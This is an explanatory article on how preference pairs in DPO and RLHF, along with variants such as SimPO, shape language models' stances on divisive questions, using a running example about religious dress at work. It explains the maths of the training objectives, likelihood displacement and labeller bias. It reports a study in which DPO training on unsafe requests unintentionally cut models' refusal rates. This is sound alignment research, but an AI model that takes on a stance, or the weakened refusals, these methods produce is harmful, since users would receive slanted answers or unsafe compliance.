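# How preference pairs in DPO and RLHF shape language models' answers to divisive social questions

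## Preference pairs and divisive questions: the background

A preference pair is a language model training example made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these pairs and use them to adjust how a model answers. Many pairs concern mathematics, code or following instructions, where people can usually agree on the better answer. Others concern subjects such as race, religion and gender, where choosing the better answer may also mean taking a side.

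### The stages of training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write that pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 of the 56 days they spent on their 32-billion-parameter model, and everything afterwards took about nine.

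Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the prompt "Should employers be allowed to ban religious dress at work?", a base model might continue with an answer, the next question of an opinion survey, or an angry comment thread, since all of these follow such questions on the web. The model picks up most of its information about headscarves, turbans and employment law at this stage.

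In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example answers. The SFT set for Olmo 3's chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, has about 2.15 million prompts. Each example contains one answer to copy and doesn't show what a worse answer would look like.

Preference training supplies that comparison. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs to give any answer a single score, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in both methods, developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually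 the SFT model, as a reference model, and training discourages the new model from differing much from it.

Training a model to prefer one answer over another can improve it even when training it to imitate the preferred kind of answer makes it worse. Ettinger and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 got worse after more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model. They then ran DPO with Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen ones, each paired with an answer from a far weaker model. The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7 in a single run.

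Many recipes now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by checking a sum or running code against its tests. No program can check whether employers should be allowed to ban headscarves, so the training signal on that question has to come from a person's judgement or from a model that stands in for a person. Even in their reinforcement-learning stage, Ettinger and colleagues had a language model grade open-ended chat answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

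### What a pair contains

The religious-dress prompt has four obvious kinds of answer.

| Answer | Content | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| For | Argues that employers should be allowed to ban religious dress, for instance to present a neutral face to customers | Support |
| Against | Argues that a ban makes some workers choose between their faith and their job | Oppose |
| Balanced | Sets out both cases and endorses neither | Neutral |
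| Refusal | Declines to discuss the question | None |

An answer's stance is the position it takes on a contested question, which can be support, oppose or neutral. A balanced answer sets out the main positions fairly without endorsing one. This is a stricter test than neutrality, since "It depends on the workplace" is neutral but doesn't set out any positions. A refusal gives no answer. Researchers who count refusals as neutral answers can mistake them for balance.

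Four answers make six possible pairs and, since either answer in a pair can be preferred, twelve possible training examples. Preferring Balanced over For discourages the model from taking the For side, while preferring Balanced over Refusal encourages it to engage. Preferring Against over For pushes it towards a stance. The labeller who decides which answer is better, either a person or a model used as an AI judge, may see only two of the four. If every pair for this prompt compares Balanced with For, the data contain no direct evidence about how Against should rank.

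A bare label also records which answer was chosen but not why. Suppose Against is written in clear paragraphs and For is a misspelt rant. A labeller who favours bans might still choose Against because it is better written, and the resulting pair would look the same as one from a labeller who opposes bans. In this report, a dataset's value gap is how far its chosen and rejected answers differ in stance, as opposed to style or quality.

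Ettinger and colleagues found that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and that larger models write longer ones, so the chosen answers in their pairs ran long. For the chat and multi-turn portions of the data, they kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. On prompts about religious dress, a preference for length will tend to favour Balanced answers over For or Against ones unintentionally, because a Balanced answer has two cases to cover. The filter probably matters for these prompts too, though it wasn't designed for them, because a pair with a full Balanced answer and a one-line Refusal would often exceed the limit and be dropped.

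### From 2017 to 2023

Training on preference pairs began outside language in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. In March 2022 OpenAI applied the idea to a general instruction-following model, InstructGPT, using the sequence that became standard: SFT on human demonstrations, a reward model trained on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning. A month later Anthropic described the work behind HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless"), a public dataset of paired replies in which human labellers judged which reply was more helpful or less harmful. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of an online course on the subject that many groups were then struggling to build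 open versions of RLHF at all. They took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Much of that data came from UltraFeedback (2023), a set of answers rated by an AI judge instead of people, which Lambert calls the first prominent open dataset of its kind.

### Where pairs stand in 2026

Ai2 publishes the most complete line of open post-training recipes. In a June 2026 Interconnects conversation, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, trace these recipes back to Tülu 3 in November 2024. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OLMo 2 applied the same recipe a month later, and Olmo 3 kept the three stages while adding reasoning.

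Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides into three groups. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. No judge compares these answers; the developers assume that the larger model wrote the better one. An AI judge picked the winners in another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. By the prompt counts in the Olmo 3 report, roughly a tenth of the prompts come from safety datasets. Others come from mathematics, code, science and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the report lists no category for contested social questions.

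So if a WildChat user asked about religious dress and the prompt was in the first group, the chosen answer would be whatever Qwen3 32B wrote, even if no one at Ai2 had a view on the matter. The team did know that answers can reflect political values, and they filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values" from the reasoning model's SFT data. But such a filter catches only the positions the developers thought to look for.

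Assuming that a strong model's response is better than a weak model's, instead of having a judge compare them, may not work everywhere. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from one strong and one weak model raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's benchmark average by about half a point, while an older and more varied Ai2 preference mix raised it by more than three points.

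Other open projects publish their pairs too. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two public DPO datasets, one for each of two model sizes. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), that model's developers reused one of Olmo 3's preference sets, so any slant in those pairs can now affect a second model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family of models whose developers release the preference pairs, the larger pool of graded answers behind them, and a charter of the values that the models should follow. The developers train their 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and then align it with the charter in a separate stage.

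Some of these projects also release a copy of the model after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists such checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Anyone can use them to compare a model's answers to the religious-dress question before and after its DPO stage.

Timbers observes in the June conversation that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading developers' recipes, and that preferences now enter through the reward in the reinforcement-learning stage. Lambert considers DPO a route to a solid model, though not to the best one. Comparisons may still matter at the frontier, but they are harder to see there. Lambert guesses that some human preference data remain in use and that synthetic data play a much bigger part. He has spent years building these recipes and still has to guess, so outsiders can't expect to know which answer a closed developer marked as chosen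 on a question about religion.

The problem also affects models with downloadable weights. Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest of these typically come without the data, recipes and values behind them. Outsiders can sometimes train a closed model on their own pairs. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's DPO service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 pairs, all favouring the kind of response they wanted to strengthen. Researchers can measure the effects of new pairs this way, but they can't recover the pairs that OpenAI used.

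### Three kinds of divisive content

"Divisive" covers prompts that call for quite different answers, and much confusion about bias in language models comes from treating them alike.

The religious-dress prompt raises a disagreement about values. Two people can agree on every fact about customers, uniforms and the law and still disagree about the answer, because one gives more weight to religious freedom and the other to an employer's freedom to set the rules. Evidence alone can't settle whether For or Against is the better answer. The usual argument for marking Balanced as chosen is that the model serves people on both sides, and that readers who have seen both arguments can still make up their own minds. This argument is reasonable, but it is itself a value judgement. Someone who regards a ban as plain discrimination would object that Balanced presents an injustice as an open question,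 and would mark Against as chosen. A developer who always marks Balanced as chosen is overruling that person, perhaps rightly.

If the prompt is instead "Does EU law forbid every workplace ban on religious dress?", the subject is just as heated, but the answer is no. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a private employer's general rule against visible political, philosophical and religious signs is not direct discrimination, though it may be indirect discrimination if the employer cannot justify it. The chosen answer should be the accurate one, because an answer that gave "yes" and "no" equal room would mislead the reader while looking fair. If a factual question has no settled answer yet, for instance because the studies are few or conflict, the accurate answer is that it is unsettled.

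Suppose instead that a user asks for jokes that present women in headscarves as too stupid to employ. This request is meant to demean a group, so a Balanced answer has no second side to present. Refusal should beat any answer that supplies the jokes, but an answer that declines to write them and offers to discuss the dispute over dress codes is better still. The same Refusal should lose on the original prompt, where it withholds a legitimate discussion. If Refusal wins in many training pairs whose prompts mention Islam, the model may learn to avoid the topic altogether instead of declining only the insults.

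The Swiss charter covers these matters in separate articles on standards of knowledge and reasoning, preventing harm, and resolving value conflicts. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation of those models, describes a survey in which respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as by far the most important. They also ranked harm prevention highly and value conflicts relatively low. The developers then gave an AI judge the full charter and had it give each answer to a controversial question a single grade from 1 to 9, which had to cover accuracy, harm and fairness between rival values.

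Preference pairs have the same difficulty because real prompts mix the three kinds. The prompt "Every other country bans headscarves at work and those women never fit in anyway, so why shouldn't my boss?" contains a false claim, a slur on a group and a question about values. A good answer would correct the claim, decline to endorse the slur and set out the cases for and against the policy. But the labeller may have to choose between an answer that corrects the claim but argues Against, and one that is Balanced but leaves the claim uncorrected. Some labellers will put accuracy first and others balance, and the pair will record which answer they preferred but not why.

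## How a chosen and a rejected answer change the model

Suppose a labeller reads the answers For and Against to the religious-dress prompt and marks For as chosen. Training has to turn that one bit of information into small changes to billions of numbers inside the language model. RLHF and DPO do this differently, but both rely on the same assumption about how people choose between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so it is easiest to follow RLHF first.

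### From pairs to scores

Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a score, r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(For beats Against) = exp(r(For)) / (exp(r(For)) + exp(r(Against))) = σ(r(For) − r(Against))

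Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

Because each answer has only one score, the differences between scores must add up. If labellers prefer Balanced to For 73% of the time, and For to Refusal 73% of the time, each difference is 1. Balanced therefore scores 2 higher than Refusal, and the model predicts that labellers will prefer it 88% of the time. This is plausible when answers differ in clarity or accuracy, but it is a stronger assumption for a question about values, where the labellers may be two groups with opposite rankings.

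In RLHF, developers estimate the scores with a reward model. They often start from the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair they compute

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is the negative (natural) logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labeller's actual choice. If the reward model scores For and Against equally, the loss is 0.693. If it puts For ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.127, and if it puts Against ahead by 2, the loss is 2.127. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, and the pairs that the reward model currently ranks wrongly have the largest effect.

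The trained reward model can also score answers that no labeller has read. If the pairs only mention headscarves, it will still score an answer about turbans or crucifixes, and that score will reflect what it learned from the headscarf pairs.

### From scores to a trained model

In the next stage the language model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers train the language model to maximise

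average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the answers that the model in training writes, and it is zero if the two models are identical. Beta (β) sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model.

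Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that moves too far from them may get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the language model may also give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It gives each answer the reward

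r(y) − β × (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))

so an answer earns less if the model has become much more likely to write it than the reference model was. PPO then raises the probability of answers that earned more than expected, lowers the probability of those that earned less, and limits the size of each step. A further network, the critic, estimates what to expect. As Liu and colleagues note, newer methods such as GRPO do without the critic, which saves memory.

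By this point the developers use only the reward model's scores for whatever the language model now writes. They no longer use the original pairs of For and Against texts that the labeller read.

### How strongly the reference model holds

PPO approaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty by trial and error, but a few lines of algebra give it exactly. Lambert sets out the steps. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so that the task is to minimise the average of

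log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, fixes that, and adds only a constant that π can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible model is therefore

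π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose that when the SFT model takes a side on religious dress, it argues Against 90% of the time and For 10%. Suppose also that the reward model scores For higher by 2, which under Bradley-Terry means that 88% of labellers would prefer it. For simplicity, this example treats each side as a single answer and ignores Balanced and Refusal. With β = 1, For's share of 0.1 grows by a factor of exp(2), about 7.39, to 0.739, while Against stays at 0.9. After rescaling so that the shares sum to 1, For ends at 45%. The trained model therefore still argues Against 55% of the time, although 88% of labellers would prefer For.

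| β | Factor applied to For, exp(2/β) | For's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49 | 14% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 485 million | almost 100% |

When β = 1, the model stops at 45% For because that share maximizes the objective, which is the average reward minus the penalty. Against has a reward of 0 here, and For has a reward of 2. Staying at 10% For gives an average reward of 0.20 with no penalty. Switching entirely to For raises the average reward to 2.00, but the penalty is 2.30, so the total is −0.30. At 45%, the total is 0.49.

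A trained model's stance depends on the preference pairs, the model's stance before preference training, and β. Two developers who use the same pairs can therefore end up with models that lean in opposite directions. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1 in DPO. At 0.1, in theory, the reference model's leaning hardly matters, and even a 60% majority among labellers would turn an evenly split model into one that takes the majority's side 98% of the time. Training usually stops well before this theoretical optimum, so the table is better read as showing where each β pulls the model than where the model will end up.

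### How DPO skips the reward model

The formula for the best model is no direct use for training, because Z is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(y) = β × log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Any reward implies a best model, and this equation runs the other way, from a model to the reward for which it would be best. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The β × log Z term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula, and replacing π_opt with the model in training, gives

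margin = β × (log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. So developers can train on it directly, without having the model write answers during training.

Each logarithm in the margin is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The margin is therefore β times the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's change. At the start neither has changed, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, whichever answer the model is more likely to give. In the nine-to-one case, if For became as likely as Against, the loss would fall only to 0.59 at β = 0.1.

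The gradient gives the direction in which each training step changes the model's parameters. A step moves them along

β × w × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)), where w = σ(−margin)

The part in brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The weight w starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27 once the margin reaches 1, and to 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs the model has already learned have little further effect. A pair that conflicts with the rest of the data keeps a high weight, so if most pairs favour Against and a few favour For, each of those few will affect the model more than each majority pair as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

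"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports tests of DPO on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. None of these tasks involved a contested opinion.

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover the answers that matter. In practice, gaps in coverage make them differ. If every pair compares Balanced with For and the language model starts to argue Against during PPO, the reward model will still score those answers, though the score may be a poor guess. A standard DPO run uses only the texts in the pairs, so it has no direct way to correct this drift. Lambert thinks this dependence on a fixed dataset is one reason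 for DPO's slightly lower ceiling, but he also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### SimPO: no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) pointed out in *SimPO* that DPO trains a model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than a reference model does, but the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In their DPO models, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

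SimPO replaces the comparison with the reference model by that average:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × average log π per token of chosen − β × average log π per token of rejected − γ)

The constant γ is a fixed margin by which the chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues recommend values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5, with β between 2.0 and 2.5. Averaging over tokens stops the length of an answer from dominating its score. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

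On a divisive question, DPO initially gives the same weight to a pair that favours For and a pair that favours Against. SimPO has no reference model, so if the model already finds Against more likely, the pair that favours For starts with a larger loss and a larger weight, and training pushes harder against the model's existing leaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model trained without a reference is also freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues report that their models still stayed fairly close to the starting point, which they attribute to small learning steps, varied data and the robustness of language models.

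### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, with β = 0.1 and a pair that prefers Balanced to For, Balanced's log-probability might fall by 1 during training and For's by 11. The margin is then 0.1 × (−1 + 11) = 1.0, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313. A developer who watches only the loss will conclude that training is working. The loss would be the same if Balanced had risen by 5 and For had fallen by 5.

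Both answers have become less likely, so the model now puts more probability on answers that nobody labelled, because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the model originally gave Balanced 40% of the time, For 30%, Against 20% and Refusal 10%. A fall of 1 in log-probability cuts Balanced to about 15%, and the probability of For drops to almost zero. If Against and Refusal grow in proportion, they reach 57% and 28%, so the model now mostly argues Against, even though the developer trained it to prefer balance.

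Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. Likelihood displacement isn't rare, and Lambert shows an example from a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, in which the margin widens while the chosen answers become less probable.

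Razin and colleagues produced the effect in a very simple setting. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model agreed with it. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

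A DPO step can make the chosen answer less likely when the rejected answer is similar, because the model uses shared parameters for both. If it could adjust each answer's score separately, the step would always make the chosen answer more likely. A language model has a vector for each word, and it gives a word a higher probability the more closely its internal state points along that vector. Training "No" over "Never" moves the state along the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels the large part that the two vectors share, presumably including whatever makes both words negative, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

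For full-length answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers are. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers fell further in probability when the score was higher. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted this fall.

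The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but they refused fewer. Both models already refused most such requests. Each wrote two answers per request, and the labels ranked refusals above compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a small reward model chose the preferred one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

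Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer, also raised refusal rates, but by less.

Pairs on divisive questions could easily have the same structure. If a model already gives a Balanced answer most of the time, two samples from it will usually both be Balanced, and the labeller will choose between them on wording. Pairs this similar caused displacement in the refusal experiment, and here the lost probability could go to For, Against or Refusal. This is an extrapolation, since Razin and colleagues worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters and didn't train on long answers to contested questions. They also note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Developers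 can check for it with little extra work by tracking the chosen answer's probability alongside the loss.

### Which half of the pair matters more

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained with DPO learns mainly from the chosen answer or from the rejected one. This matters when a question has several possible stances. If the model learns mainly from the chosen answer, a pair that prefers Balanced to For teaches it to write Balanced answers. If it learns mainly from the rejected answer, the same pair mainly teaches it to avoid For, which it could do equally well by writing Against answers.

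Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. They started from the SFT version of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. When they trained on UltraFeedback prompts and always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best answer, replacing a high-quality rejected answer with the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. In further runs, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed about the same, while widening the gap by changing only the rejected answer added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

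They also offer a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, which doesn't require Bradley-Terry to hold but does treat the chosen and rejected answers as independent draws:

π_DPO(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × (share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers)^(1/β)

If Against makes up 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones, its ratio is 1 and the data don't push the model toward or away from it. On this account, a model's stance changes because of an imbalance between the chosen and rejected answers, called the value gap. The stance experiments described later test whether this holds in practice.

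Another of their theorems doesn't describe neural networks. It states that a training step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer appears nowhere in the data, but in the "No" over "Never" experiment, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply even though "Yes" wasn't in the pair. The theorem may hold for an idealised model with a separate setting for each answer.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected answer dominates. The DPO loss can approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, almost whatever happens to the chosen one. This is because the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. If the chosen answer starts at 40%, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.92, when it reaches 100%. If the rejected answer starts at 10% and falls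 to 0.001%, its log-probability drops by about 9.2, ten times as much, and it can keep falling.

That argument is strongest for toy examples. The exact wording of a real 300-word answer starts out extremely unlikely, so the chosen answer's probability has plenty of room to rise. Cho and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in a real model, though under unusual conditions. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, and the log-probabilities of both answers fell, with the rejected answer's falling faster.

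Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer's probability. It replaces the rejected answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, this raised the small model's score from 25.25 to 27.15 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 72.73 to 74.28. The gains are modest, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

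The two positions are more compatible than they look. Cho and colleagues mostly describe which answer's probability changes during training, while Pan and colleagues measure how good the finished model is. The rejected answer could cause most of the change in probability while the quality of the chosen answer determines how good the model becomes.

The Olmo 3 results described earlier are a bigger problem for Pan and colleagues' claim that DPO nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen answers when the model being trained keeps supplying the rejected ones. In their experiment, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8. But with Olmo 3, DPO helped where more SFT on the same strong model's answers had hurt. Lambert takes work of this kind to mean that the gap between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The models' different starting points may explain the conflict. SFT alone raised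 the score of Pan and colleagues' model from 12.7 to 35.8, so that model had a lot left to learn by imitation, while Olmo 3 apparently did not.

Neither group varied the stance of the answers while holding quality fixed, so the dispute remains open for divisive questions. A developer who wants Balanced answers can avoid relying on either side being right by pairing chosen Balanced answers with rejected For, Against and Refusal answers in similar numbers. Training then pushes down the probability of all three, which are the obvious alternatives the model might otherwise shift toward.

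### What a pair cannot express

A pair doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the DPO gradient can't isolate it. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a DPO step applies the same weight w to every token of the chosen answer, and the same weight in the opposite direction to every token of the rejected one. If For opens with a statistic and Against opens with an anecdote, choosing For pushes the model towards using statistics as well as towards supporting dress bans. Over thousands of pairs, features that occur equally often in chosen and rejected answers should roughly cancel, but a feature that keeps appearing in the chosen answers will not, whether or not any labeller cared about it.

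A preference pair also doesn't record how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen answer. One labeller may find Balanced slightly clearer than For, and another may find For appalling, but their labels produce the same pair and the same loss. Liu and colleagues list this among DPO's key limitations. To account for strength, a variant that Lambert describes, called offset DPO, requires a larger margin for stronger preferences, but it needs a dataset that records strength. Collecting several labels for the same pair gives some indication of strength, but merging them into one winner discards that information when people disagree.

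A labeller also cannot use a pair to show that both answers are bad. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, so scores of 7 and 5 fit a pair as well as scores of −5 and −7. Suppose both answers to the earlier request for insulting jokes about women in headscarves supply the jokes, and the labeller marks the milder set as chosen. DPO then treats that set as something to encourage. Razin and colleagues tested a similar case by training models only on pairs in which both answers complied with an unsafe request. Refusal rates fell, much as they had with the full dataset.

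Developers can drop such pairs, or write a better answer and mark that as chosen. They can also use a method without pairs, such as KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which trains the model on single answers labelled good or bad. They could then label both sets of jokes bad, but those labels wouldn't show the model what to write instead.

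## Who decides which answer is chosen

What a model learns from a preference pair depends on who chose the preferred answer and by what standard. Half of Olmo 3's pairs had no judge, human or AI. When there is a judge, developers ask people to use their own judgement, give them written rules, or have a language model apply written principles. These methods overlap, because a labeller with written rules still has to decide whether an answer about religious dress is fair, and someone has to write the principles that an AI judge applies.

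### Labellers' own views

Early RLHF projects left much to the labellers' judgment. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic gave crowdworkers only loose descriptions of "helpful" and "harmless" and relied on their intuitions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote instructions for about 40 contractors, whom it chose partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Among the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. A labeller in Dhaka may judge an answer about headscarves at work quite differently than a labeller in Paris would.

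Research on content moderation had already shown that ratings can vary with the raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearwords. Participants who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to rate these five as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). The racism ratings also correlated with conservatism (−0.44) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (+0.53).

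The raters' race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Black and white labellers could still get slanted labels if one attitude is common in both groups.

Conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African American English toxic but less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, so no group was simply stricter than another. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API, a popular automatic toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores that matched the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs better than those of other people. Reward models could become biased in the same way.

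Chatbot developers also need to know which requests people consider harmful, because that determines when a refusal should be chosen over a full answer. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They chose mostly borderline prompts. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Liberals had been the stricter raters of anti-Black posts, so the effect of political leaning on strictness seems to depend on the content.

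These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions among the traits. Features of the prompt explained 27%, partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to criminal and most of the variation was between prompts.

Individual views still mattered. In another test from the same study, GPT-4.1 used one person's ratings of 100 prompts to predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it used their demographic group's average ratings instead. People therefore have fairly consistent personal standards of harm, but their demographic group is a poor guide to them.

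Most preference datasets don't keep the information needed to study this. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links every verdict to a profile of the person who gave it. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted a model to behave. They then wrote their own prompts in three kinds of conversation:

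- In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything.
- In values-guided conversations, they chose something important to them or that represented their values, such as religion, family or politics.
- In controversy-guided conversations, they chose something that people in their community, culture or country disagree about.

About three in five conversations were of the second or third kind. Each opened with up to four answers from different models, which the participant scored from 1 to 100. If someone gave Balanced 80 and For 30, a developer could pair the two, with Balanced as the chosen answer, and also record the 50-point difference.

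In their PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on which participants they counted. But participants wrote their own prompts, so it's hard to tell whether two of them scored answers differently because they have different standards or because they asked about different things. Li and colleagues also point out that PRISM doesn't systematically target the cases people disagree about.

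### Training a model on each group's ratings

Labellers' views affect users only if training carries those views into the model's answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested this by training separate models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five prompts, each with an answer. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful, which gave 27,375 ratings in total.

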